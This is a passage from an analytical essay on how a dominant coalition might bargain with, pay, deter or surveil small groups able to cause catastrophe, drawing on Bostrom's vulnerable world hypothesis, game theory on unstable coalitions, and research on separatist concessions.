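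Governments can also try to prevent the attack. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while states mostly have to be deterred. Denying access also suits small groups, since threats of punishment work poorly against people nobody can identify. The United States recently introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will work on vaccines, medicines and ways to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

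### What a small group can threaten now

A few hundred people, and perhaps even one determined person, can now threaten serious disruption with cyberattacks. The attacks on the European Commission and the British welfare department stopped people from using important services, and much worse is possible. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, although the agency named China, not a small group, as the attacker best placed to do this.

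Little evidence suggests that a small group could cause a catastrophe this way. Weeks without electricity could kill many people but would probably not permanently reduce what a coalition ends up with. In the bargaining model, AI has so far mainly reduced the group's cost, *k*, and done much less to increase the coalition's loss, *D*, which limits what the coalition would concede. This could change if the coalition relied on networked AI systems to enforce its settlement, because a successful intrusion might then damage the settlement.

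In biology, novices probably can't yet make a credible threat of catastrophe, even with AI. They could cause local harm or alarm, but groups could do that before LLMs existed. A small group that includes trained biologists is more worrying. AI has probably improved its chances, but nobody has measured by how much, and the trial of novices provides almost no evidence about trained biologists.

This uncertainty greatly affects the group's leverage. Suppose the coalition would lose 90 out of 100 in a pandemic, and the group would certainly start one if it could. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that it can, the coalition should concede at most 0.09 to remove the danger. At one in 20, it should concede up to 4.5. The published evidence is not enough to distinguish between these estimates for a group of trained biologists with the best models of 2026.

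## When very many people can cause mass destruction

A dominant coalition can bargain with one armed group or try to hunt it down. If destructive tools keep getting cheaper, the coalition could instead face thousands of people who can each cause a catastrophe. Almost none of them ever would, but the coalition would need every one of them to hold back, year after year.

### Easy nukes

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on his idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

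Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Even if it had banned glass, people could still have found pieces everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

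Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world first changes a great deal. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Three features of the present world create the danger. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. Countries have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so much that a few would help to destroy civilization even if it harmed them greatly. He calls these few the apocalyptic residual, which includes not only omnicidal groups but also someone who would blow up a city for revenge.

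The easier a weapon is to make, the less damage each one has to do to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. He leaves open whether any such technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

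### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

Suppose *N* people can attack, and each does so in a given year with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that none attacks is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With 10,000 people and a *q* of 1 in 10,000, this is about 63 per cent a year.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this reasoning to estimate how long civilizations last. He assumes that *N* and *q* stay constant and that the first attack ends the civilization. It would then last about 1/(*Nq*) years on average, with an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(*Nq*) years. In this table, *q* is always 1 in 10,000.

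| People able to attack | Chance of an attack within a year | Time until an attack is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 10% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8 months |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% | 25 days |

Sotos estimated how many people might be able to use some future genetic weapon by counting the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million names, of which about 180,000 appeared on at least five articles. He showed that if a million people were able to attack, and each had a one in a billion chance of doing so each year, civilization would have an even chance of ending within about 700 years. He suggested that this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

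Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, the world would have about 8,000 such people. But if scientists are as likely as anyone else to belong to this group, there is only about a 16 per cent chance that the 180,000 experienced authors include even one. A weapon that only an experienced geneticist can make is therefore much less dangerous than one anybody can make, even if both do the same damage.

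The assumption that people's risks are independent matters a great deal. Sotos says that letting *q*, the chance that a given person attacks in a given year, vary would make lifetimes even shorter. This is right if some people are more dangerous than others, because one person who is certain to attack is enough, but wrong if nobody knows how dangerous people are in general. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be zero for everyone or 2 in 10,000 for everyone, so that its average is still 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 10,000 people attacks within a year is then 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the risks are independent. The chance of getting through ten years without an attack is at least 50 per cent, compared with about 1 in 22,000 if the risks are independent.

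Attackers may also act together. If the 10,000 people belonged to 100 groups whose members always acted as one, the chance of an attack within a year would be only 1 per cent. The yearly chance of a successful attack would also be about 1 per cent if the 10,000 acted separately but only one attempt in a hundred succeeded. But one spectacular attack would probably inspire others.

The model leaves out anything survivors might learn from an attack. That makes sense for a weapon that ends civilization, but a government that had lost one city would do a great deal to protect the rest. These corrections can change the yearly risk so much that the lifetimes are not useful as forecasts, but the lifetimes do show that a very small *q* is not reassuring when *N* is very large.

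### Three bags of garbage

Suppose that nobody wants destruction for its own sake, and that everyone with a weapon would give it up in exchange for something. They may still fail to reach a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome, whoever has the legal rights to begin with, but this can fail when there are more than two parties.

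The standard counterexample comes from *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969). In a version with three neighbours, Ann, Bob and Carol each have one bag of garbage and can dump it in anyone's yard. A neighbour loses 1 for each bag that ends up in their yard. The neighbours can pay each other, but they can't keep a bag out of their yard.

If Ann and Bob team up, they can dump both their bags on Carol. She can only dump her one bag on one of them in return, so the pair loses at most 1 in total. Any other pair can do the same. But all three together have three bags to put somewhere, so they must lose 3 in total.

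Let their losses under some agreement be *a*, *b* and *c*. A pair will walk out if it is losing more than 1, so a stable agreement needs

*a* + *b* ≤ 1, *a* + *c* ≤ 1 and *b* + *c* ≤ 1.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≤ 3, so the total loss can be at most 1.5. But the total is 3, so no division satisfies every pair. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, and in this game it is empty.

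Suppose the neighbours agree to bear 1 each. Ann and Bob can then break away and dump on Carol, so that they bear a half each and Carol bears 2. Carol can offer Ann a better deal, in which the two of them dump on Bob, with Ann bearing a quarter and Carol three quarters. Bob would then bear 2, so he would have good reason to make Carol an offer.

In this version, three bags cause a total loss of 3 wherever they land, so quarrelling doesn't add to the neighbours' total loss, though they never settle who bears it. Ambec and Kervinio (2014), in *Cooperative decision-making for the provision of a locally undesirable facility*, describe a version in which quarrelling does add to the total. One bag in a yard causes its owner a loss of 1, but two or three bags cause a loss of 2. The neighbours would do best to put all three bags in one yard, for a total loss of 2, and compensate the owner. But any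 pair can still limit its combined loss to 1 by dumping its bags on the third neighbour, so no compensation scheme is stable. If a pair breaks away, the total loss is 3.

Dumping a bag of garbage gets rid of it, while an attacker usually loses something by attacking, so the game is a better model of armed groups deciding whom to threaten than of actual attacks. Two of three armed factions might agree to spare each other and take what they can from the third, which could then try to buy one of them off, as Carol did.

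The neighbours could reach a stable outcome if they couldn't pay each other. One such outcome, in Abe's *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*, is a cycle in which Ann dumps on Bob, Bob on Carol and Carol on Ann. If Ann joined Bob in dumping on Carol, Bob would be better off, but Ann would still have Carol's bag and Bob couldn't reward her for helping. In another, which Abe calls bullying, everyone dumps on the neighbour with the smallest bag, who can do the least in return. Bullying is stable if people break away only when they would gain no matter what the others did next, so a stable settlement can still treat its weakest party terribly.

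### Threats that add up to too much

Vohra and Ray treat a coalition's threat as a constraint on any deal, but they also ask whether the threat is believable. They work out what everyone else would do if the group walked out, and count only what the group would then get. In their theory, two parties can always reach an efficient deal, but three or more may be unable to.

In one example, three countries can each pay to reduce pollution. All three benefit equally from any reduction, and each country's costs rise steeply as it does more. The example assumes that the countries are identical and that those that cooperate get equal shares.

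| Who cooperates | Payoff to each cooperating country | Payoff to each country outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| Two countries | 2.89 | 3.50 | 9.27 |
| All three | 3.46 | – | 10.39 |

A country that leaves the full agreement gains slightly, because the other two still do better if they keep cooperating with each other. To keep all three, the agreement would have to give each about 3.50, or 10.49 in total, but it produces only 10.39. One country therefore stays out, and the three together get about a tenth less than they could have.

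This depends on what a departing country expects the others to do. If its departure would make the other two stop cooperating, it would get only 2.67 by leaving, so it would stay. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* likewise finds a stable pollution agreement, with payments between countries, under a particular assumption about how the remaining countries would behave.

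Armed groups that bargain separately can easily demand more in total than is available. In the earlier Nash example, one group's threat was worth 19 out of 100. Six such groups, each bargaining as though it were the only one, would demand a total of 114.

Having many potential attackers also makes it harder to pay them not to attack. Suppose the 10,000 people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking this year would each reliably refrain if paid. The coalition would lose 90 out of 100 in the first attack and nothing more in later ones. Paying only one person is worth just 0.0033 to the coalition, because the other 9,999 are as dangerous as before. But once everyone else has accepted, paying the last person is worth 0.009, nearly three times as much. Each person therefore has a reason to wait until the others have accepted.

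If all 10,000 people demanded 0.009 each, the total would be 90. Paying it would prevent an expected loss of only 57, so the coalition should refuse. It should be willing to pay up to about 0.0057 each, but only if everyone accepts, and nobody can accept on behalf of the others. Paying people for having weapons would also give those without weapons a reason to build them.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom doesn't think milder measures would be enough. Deterrence can't stop people who will accept any punishment. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because it would prevent devastation only if the remaining people were too few to cause it. If one person could kill everyone, the residual would have to be empty to prevent this.

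Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing and global governance could protect the world against the whole range of such technologies. This would be a strategy of denial on an enormous scale. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

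The policing would have to be extremely reliable. If it stopped 99 per cent of attacks by the 10,000 people, the chance of one getting through would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent a year. But over a century, the chance would be about 63 per cent. To keep the risk over a century to 1 per cent, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attacks.

The monitoring would also have to cover every country. If one country had 1 per cent of the people able to cause mass destruction and didn't watch them, it would add a risk of 1 per cent a year, however careful other countries were. Bostrom therefore thinks somebody must be able to force every country to comply. He notes that either a world government or a single superpower could do this.

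He doesn't claim that such a system would be worth having overall, and he says little about its dangers because he thinks they are well known. It could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority control how everyone else lives. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, people might never get to try anything else. Excluded groups would have the most to fear, because they would lose their leverage and the coalition could watch them organize even peaceful opposition.

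Innocent people would suffer from false alarms. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were planning attacks, and the system for detecting them wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

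The system would take years to build, while instructions for a weapon could spread in days, so building it only after a dangerous technology appears could be too late. Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he concedes that this would give a future tyrant a ready-made tool. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce that danger.

### Doubts about the danger and the cure

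The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. According to Sandberg, nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

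This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already obvious. AI has since made cyberattacks cheaper, but so far they have mostly caused disruption, not mass death. But the hypothesis doesn't depend on a trend, because in the story of easy nukes, a graph of damage by small groups would have shown nothing unusual until Szilard's discovery got out.

Hanson also worries about designing institutions around extreme and unlikely cases. Stronger government might prevent some disasters and cause others, and remote possibilities are very hard to weigh against each other. This objection is especially serious for a settlement that nobody could amend.

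Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger more seriously but dislikes the proposed remedy. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. To show that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, he imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would probably never have seen a fire. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen admits that he hasn't done the detailed calculations. The inhabitants would discover the danger only by learning the chemistry needed to start such a fire.

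He doesn't think anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. How dangerous each one is also depends on what else exists. A germ does less harm where people are immune to it, and a fire does less where there are fire engines.

Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept universal surveillance and suspects there are other ways out. If people do need it, he hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would prevent catastrophes and leave everyone at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that Apple seems to do little harm with what it knows about him, though it knows far more than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen. But unlike Apple, the people running a universal surveillance system would command the police, and nobody could opt out by switching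 to a competitor. Nielsen leaves the design for later work, including what should count as beneficial, which a coalition and the groups it excludes would probably disagree about.

A less intrusive approach is to reduce the number of people who could attack. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that people wouldn't need their own machines to make it, and that some laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. Cutting the number of people who could attack from 10,000 to 100 would lower the yearly risk as much as stopping 99 per cent of attacks. But this approach would not have worked for a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

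## Whether to grant excluded groups a share

A dominant coalition that worries about excluded groups can make concessions to those that threaten it, give everyone a small share regardless of threats, refuse to share and punish attackers, or make attacks impossible. It can combine these policies, but they give outsiders very different incentives to arm themselves.

| Policy | What a harmless group gains by arming | Does it stop a group that wants only destruction? | Main weakness |
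|---|---|---|---|
| Pay groups that threaten | A share | No | New claimants |
| Give everyone a small share | Nothing, if the coalition refuses further demands | No | Some groups want more, or want something else |
| Refuse and punish | Nothing, and it risks punishment | Rarely | Attackers may be hidden or unafraid |
| Deny the capability | Nothing, because its weapon won't work | Yes, if it is thorough | Expensive, intrusive and slow to build |

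### The cost of new claimants

Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance each year of making an attack that would destroy half of the prize, and that it would not attack if the coalition granted it a share of 0.1 per cent. Over one year, granting the share prevents an expected loss of 0.5 per cent of the prize, five times what the coalition gives up. But if ten harmless groups see this and build or fake weapons to claim the same share, the coalition gives up 1.1 per cent to prevent an expected loss of 0.5 per cent, and would have done better to refuse.

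Four new claimants would use up that year's saving. But a share is permanent, so the coalition should count every year in which the group could have attacked. The next table assumes that at most one attack would occur and that the danger ends when the coalition completes its defences.

| Years until the defences are complete | Expected loss that the share prevents | Number of claimants at which payments equal the saving |
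|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 5 | 2.5% | About 25 |
| 10 | 4.8% | About 48 |
| 20 | 9.1% | About 91 |

A longer wait also gives more groups time to arm, so the larger numbers are less reassuring than they look.

Granting the first group a share and refusing the rest might be the coalition's worst choice. If the other ten groups have built real weapons and each is as dangerous as the first group was, the expected loss over the next year is about 4.8 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent before the coalition granted any shares.

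### Do concessions create new rebels?

Governments that face separatists have a similar problem. Barbara Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, studied all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were less likely to accommodate one group when their country had many ethnic groups and when valuable land might be disputed later.

Walter argues in *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) that a government may fight one group to discourage others. Her explanation comes from economics, where an established firm may start a costly price war to keep future competitors out of its market. She argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that secession would bring heavy losses.

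This suggests that governments expect concessions to attract new demands, but they could be wrong. Walter (2006), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, argues that ethnic groups decide whether to challenge a government partly based on whether it has made concessions before.

Other researchers dispute both claims. In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) built a new data set to correct the selection bias in earlier ones, and found no support for the idea that governments refuse concessions to build a reputation. In *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, Butt (2017) thinks governments care more about external security, because secession can quickly change the balance of power between countries. India, for example, treated separatists in Kashmir more harshly than those in Assam in the 1980s and 1990s. The number of ethnic groups in India can't explain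 that difference, because it was the same in both cases.

Erika Forsberg found in 2013 that ethnic groups were no more likely to fight after nearby groups had won territorial concessions. In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun try to reconcile this with Walter's results. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013 and asked which concessions led to new rebellions and who rebelled.

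When a government granted autonomy to a group it had fought, other groups with neither autonomy nor a place in government became more likely to start a war. Their chance of doing so rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect faded to almost nothing over ten years. Power-sharing deals that followed fighting raised the chance by nearly two percentage points for groups outside the government. Groups that already had a share of power showed no such increase.

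Concessions to peaceful movements did not seem to cause rebellions. This is encouraging for a coalition that wants to share before anyone threatens it, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent range runs from an 85 per cent fall in the odds of a new rebellion to odds 3.5 times as high. Bormann and Savun find only weak evidence that concessions after fighting are worse than concessions made in peacetime.

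In India in the 1950s, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru made concessions only to leaders who rejected violence, and peaceful demands for regional autonomy spread without organized armed conflict. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken her rivals, and violent movements spread across several north-eastern states. A Bodo rebel leader said in 1989 that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

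A coalition can probably expect more imitators than these governments faced. New ethnic groups can't form quickly, and a separatist war endangers whole communities, whereas any few hundred people can declare themselves a faction. The coalition also has more to lose by being firm. A government can fight a long war against one group and still benefit afterwards from its reputation for firmness, but a coalition that loses half of everything has given up a great deal for that reputation.

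### Splinter groups and the price of a seat

Mehler and Tull (2005), in *The hidden costs of power-sharing*, argue that Western governments encouraged ambitious African politicians to rebel. After the Cold War, these governments wanted to stop African wars without getting deeply involved, so they pressed the warring parties to share power. The resulting deals gave ministries to rebels with enough guns and often excluded peaceful opposition parties.

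Their main example is the RCD, a Rwandan-backed rebel movement in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A 1999 accord promised talks in which all participants would have equal status. The RCD then began to split in earnest, and the leaders of the new factions expected seats of their own. Mediators spent a long time deciding whether and how to include them. The final agreement, in 2002, gave the RCD one of the country's four vice-presidencies.

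The same person can also demand a share twice. In Chad, Moïse Ketté led a rebel movement that won recognition as a political party in 1994. He gained ministerial rank, later lost his place, and founded another rebel movement.

Mehler and Tull call their argument a hypothesis, and their cases can't establish it. Outsiders propose power-sharing where rebels are already strong, so the two would often occur together even if neither caused the other. *The Local Arena of Power Sharing*, a later paper by Mehler and Tull, reports that 18 of 19 African peace accords between 1999 and 2008 included some form of power-sharing, which leaves almost no accords without it for comparison. The RCD is also an awkward example of imitation because Rwanda largely created it. Bormann and Savun's results support the hypothesis for wars over territory, but not for rebellions aimed at taking over the central government.

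Mehler and Tull would still admit some rebel groups to negotiations, but they propose a higher threshold, which would exclude groups that prey on civilians and favour those that provide some order and security. They also want international courts to investigate crimes while a war is still going on. A coalition could adopt similar rules, but they would be hardest to apply to a group with a catastrophic weapon, because the danger that justified excluding the group would also be the coalition's reason to negotiate with it.

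### Trade and extortion

A coalition that wants to bargain with excluded groups without rewarding threats has to distinguish trade from extortion. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking the world is a better place, or that they have better met their moral obligations. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both are pleased.

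But suppose Annie had never littered before, and started only so that Bob would offer her something to stop. The terms of the deal are the same, but Bob now wishes he had never met her. This is extortion because Annie created the problem to gain from ending it.

An excluded group that accepts payment to close a laboratory is trading if it ran the laboratory for its own purposes, but extorting if it built the laboratory in the hope of being paid. A coalition that sees only the laboratory may be unable to tell which is happening.

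The answer also depends on the baseline, as does the line between deterrence and compellence. The coalition may use as its baseline a world in which the group doesn't exist, so that anything it gives the group is a loss. The group may use a world in which everyone owns an equal part of the stars. It would then see the coalition as the extortionist, because the coalition has seized the group's part and is using superior force to make the group accept nothing.

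The two sides could narrow this dispute by asking what the coalition would give each group if nobody could threaten anybody. A harmless group would get that share too, so only an amount above it rewards having a weapon. The two sides would still disagree about the size of that share, but they would be arguing about fairness instead of destructive power.

Extortion could do great harm even if few threats are carried out. Forethought worries about groups that use their own resources to create what others hate most. If they spent 1 per cent of all resources on this, and each unit of deliberate suffering counted for 100 times as much as a unit of happiness, the suffering would outweigh any good that the other 99 per cent could do. Groups with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to groups that make them.

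Giving an excluded group a share could also give it a new way to make threats, which complicates the case for sharing. A group that receives a galaxy to keep it from starting a pandemic could later threaten to fill the galaxy with suffering unless it received another. Forethought thinks people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, though it isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

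### A minimum share for everyone

Giving excluded groups a share whether or not they make threats avoids rewarding threats, but the share can't be a fixed percentage for every group. At 0.1 per cent each, a thousand groups would use up the whole prize, and any group could double its share by splitting in two. The RCD's factions hoped to gain by separating in much the same way.

An equal share for each person would remove that incentive. Suppose the coalition sets aside 1 per cent of the prize and divides it among the 8 billion people alive on a fixed date. If the prize is a billion times the energy Earth receives from sunlight, as in Forethought's example of a single country's gains in space, a group of 300 people would get energy equal to more than a third of the sunlight that now reaches Earth. The date is fixed so that groups can't increase their shares by adding members.

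A small share would be more than enough for many groups. Forethought points out that some moral views can easily be satisfied with a tiny fraction of all resources, and recommends giving their supporters that fraction. Doing so would produce a future that many people would consider nearly ideal, so the coalition would have reason to do it even if nobody had a weapon.

Other groups want as much as they can get. For 300 people, the 0.1 per cent share in the earlier example is more than two million times as large as the equal share, so they would still gain a great deal from a successful threat. Forethought also expects that very rich people may start to value further resources in proportion to their quantity once they have satisfied their more modest wants, so a share that satisfies a group now may not be enough later.

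People might also lose the minimum share by selling it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Forethought recounts that most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. It suggests limiting how much of their future claims people may trade away early. For a coalition worried about excluded groups, such a limit would also keep people from becoming excluded again by selling their shares.

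Even a generous and permanent share would leave some groups hostile. Omnicidal groups would still want to kill everyone. Other groups might object to what happens on everyone else's share. For example, a group that considers farming animals for meat an atrocity wherever it happens would not be satisfied with its own galaxy while people farmed animals in another.

A harder case is a group whose values require harming others, such as one that wants to keep slaves. The coalition could give it resources but forbid slavery, as Forethought suggests for uses that cause major harm. The group might then place little value on its share. If its members mainly want to feel like masters, they might accept servants that look human but have no conscious experience. If they want real victims, the coalition can satisfy them only by letting them harm others, whose claim to protection is much stronger than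 the group's claim to a share.

A coalition could also use restrictions on harm as an excuse to exclude groups. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban the things a minority values most. It compares this to the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which people who care only about pleasure could see as a ban on some of the best things money can buy. If a coalition let groups own galaxies but banned everything they wanted to do there, it would not be giving them a real share.

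### Punishment and denial

The coalition still needs a response to groups that reject the minimum share or demand more. Threatening to punish attackers takes few resources if nobody attacks, but it deters only people whom the coalition can find and who fear the punishment. In a study of separatist wars, Bormann and Savun found signs that a government's victory over one group deterred others, but the effect was not statistically significant in almost all versions of their analysis. Governments that defeated a group and then granted it autonomy anyway were especially likely to face new rebellions, perhaps because they had shown that a group could gain from a war even if it lost.

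Denial, which means making attacks less likely to succeed, works whatever the attackers want. It becomes more valuable as the number of armed groups grows, while paying the groups becomes more expensive. If one group has a 1 per cent chance of destroying half the prize in a given year, defences that halve that chance save 0.25 per cent of the prize on average. With ten such groups, the same defences save about 2.3 per cent. Defending against ten groups might not cost much more than defending against one, because a vaccine or a software repair protects against every group that would use the same method.

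Strong denial may require surveillance that many people would find intolerable. It would also remove the coalition's selfish reason for sharing, because if no group could hurt the coalition, it could abolish the minimum share without fear. The share would then depend on the coalition's generosity, or on laws it could not easily change. Forethought offers one reason for generosity. People who are unsure which moral view is correct should prefer a future in which supporters of several views hold resources, since they would otherwise be betting everything on one view.

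### Acting before the opportunity closes

A group has leverage only while the coalition is vulnerable. If the coalition finishes its defences, or an AI-enforced settlement puts the resources out of everyone's reach, the group can no longer win anything with its weapon. The table of claimants shows that the coalition should be willing to concede up to 4.8 per cent of the prize to remove the danger from one group with ten years to go, but at most 0.5 per cent with one year to go, so it gains by stalling.

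The group can see this too, and may decide to act while it still can. Suppose its members would lose the equivalent of 0.02 per cent of the prize by attacking, but would have a 30 per cent chance of delaying the defences long enough for the coalition to give in and grant the group 0.1 per cent. The expected benefit is 0.03 per cent, so the group gains 0.01 per cent on average. Once the defences are complete, the group would only lose by attacking. The approaching deadline therefore gives it a selfish reason to carry out its threat, which it lacked in most of the earlier examples.

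A guaranteed share could remove that reason even if it were much smaller than the group's demand. If the members would forfeit a share of 0.02 per cent by attacking, the attack would leave them 0.01 per cent worse off. But that share is hundreds of thousands of times what 300 people would get from the equal division described above. The minimum share would restrain them only if they had modest wants or a much smaller chance of success.

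The coalition could also make its settlement less final. Forethought suggests that great powers might divide only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years or so, then renegotiate. It cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. An excluded group that expects a later review has more reason to wait than one facing a permanent constitution.

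However, Forethought warns that whoever has become stronger by the time of the review will get better terms, and that the parties may race for the best position. A small group would expect to lose that race. By the first review, the coalition might have finished its defences, leaving the group with little leverage. The group would therefore have reason to insist on a guarantee now, and the coalition would have reason to postpone one.

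It would therefore be safer for the coalition to guarantee the minimum share before building defences, so that a group that accepted the share had less to fear from them. If the coalition instead announces that a group will get nothing and then spends ten years building defences, the group has a grievance and a reason to attack before they are finished. The coalition could build the defences secretly, but a group that discovered them might assume the worst and attack at once, perhaps with an untested weapon it could not control. The guarantee would have to remain binding after the group had lost its leverage, and the group would have to believe this while it could still attack.
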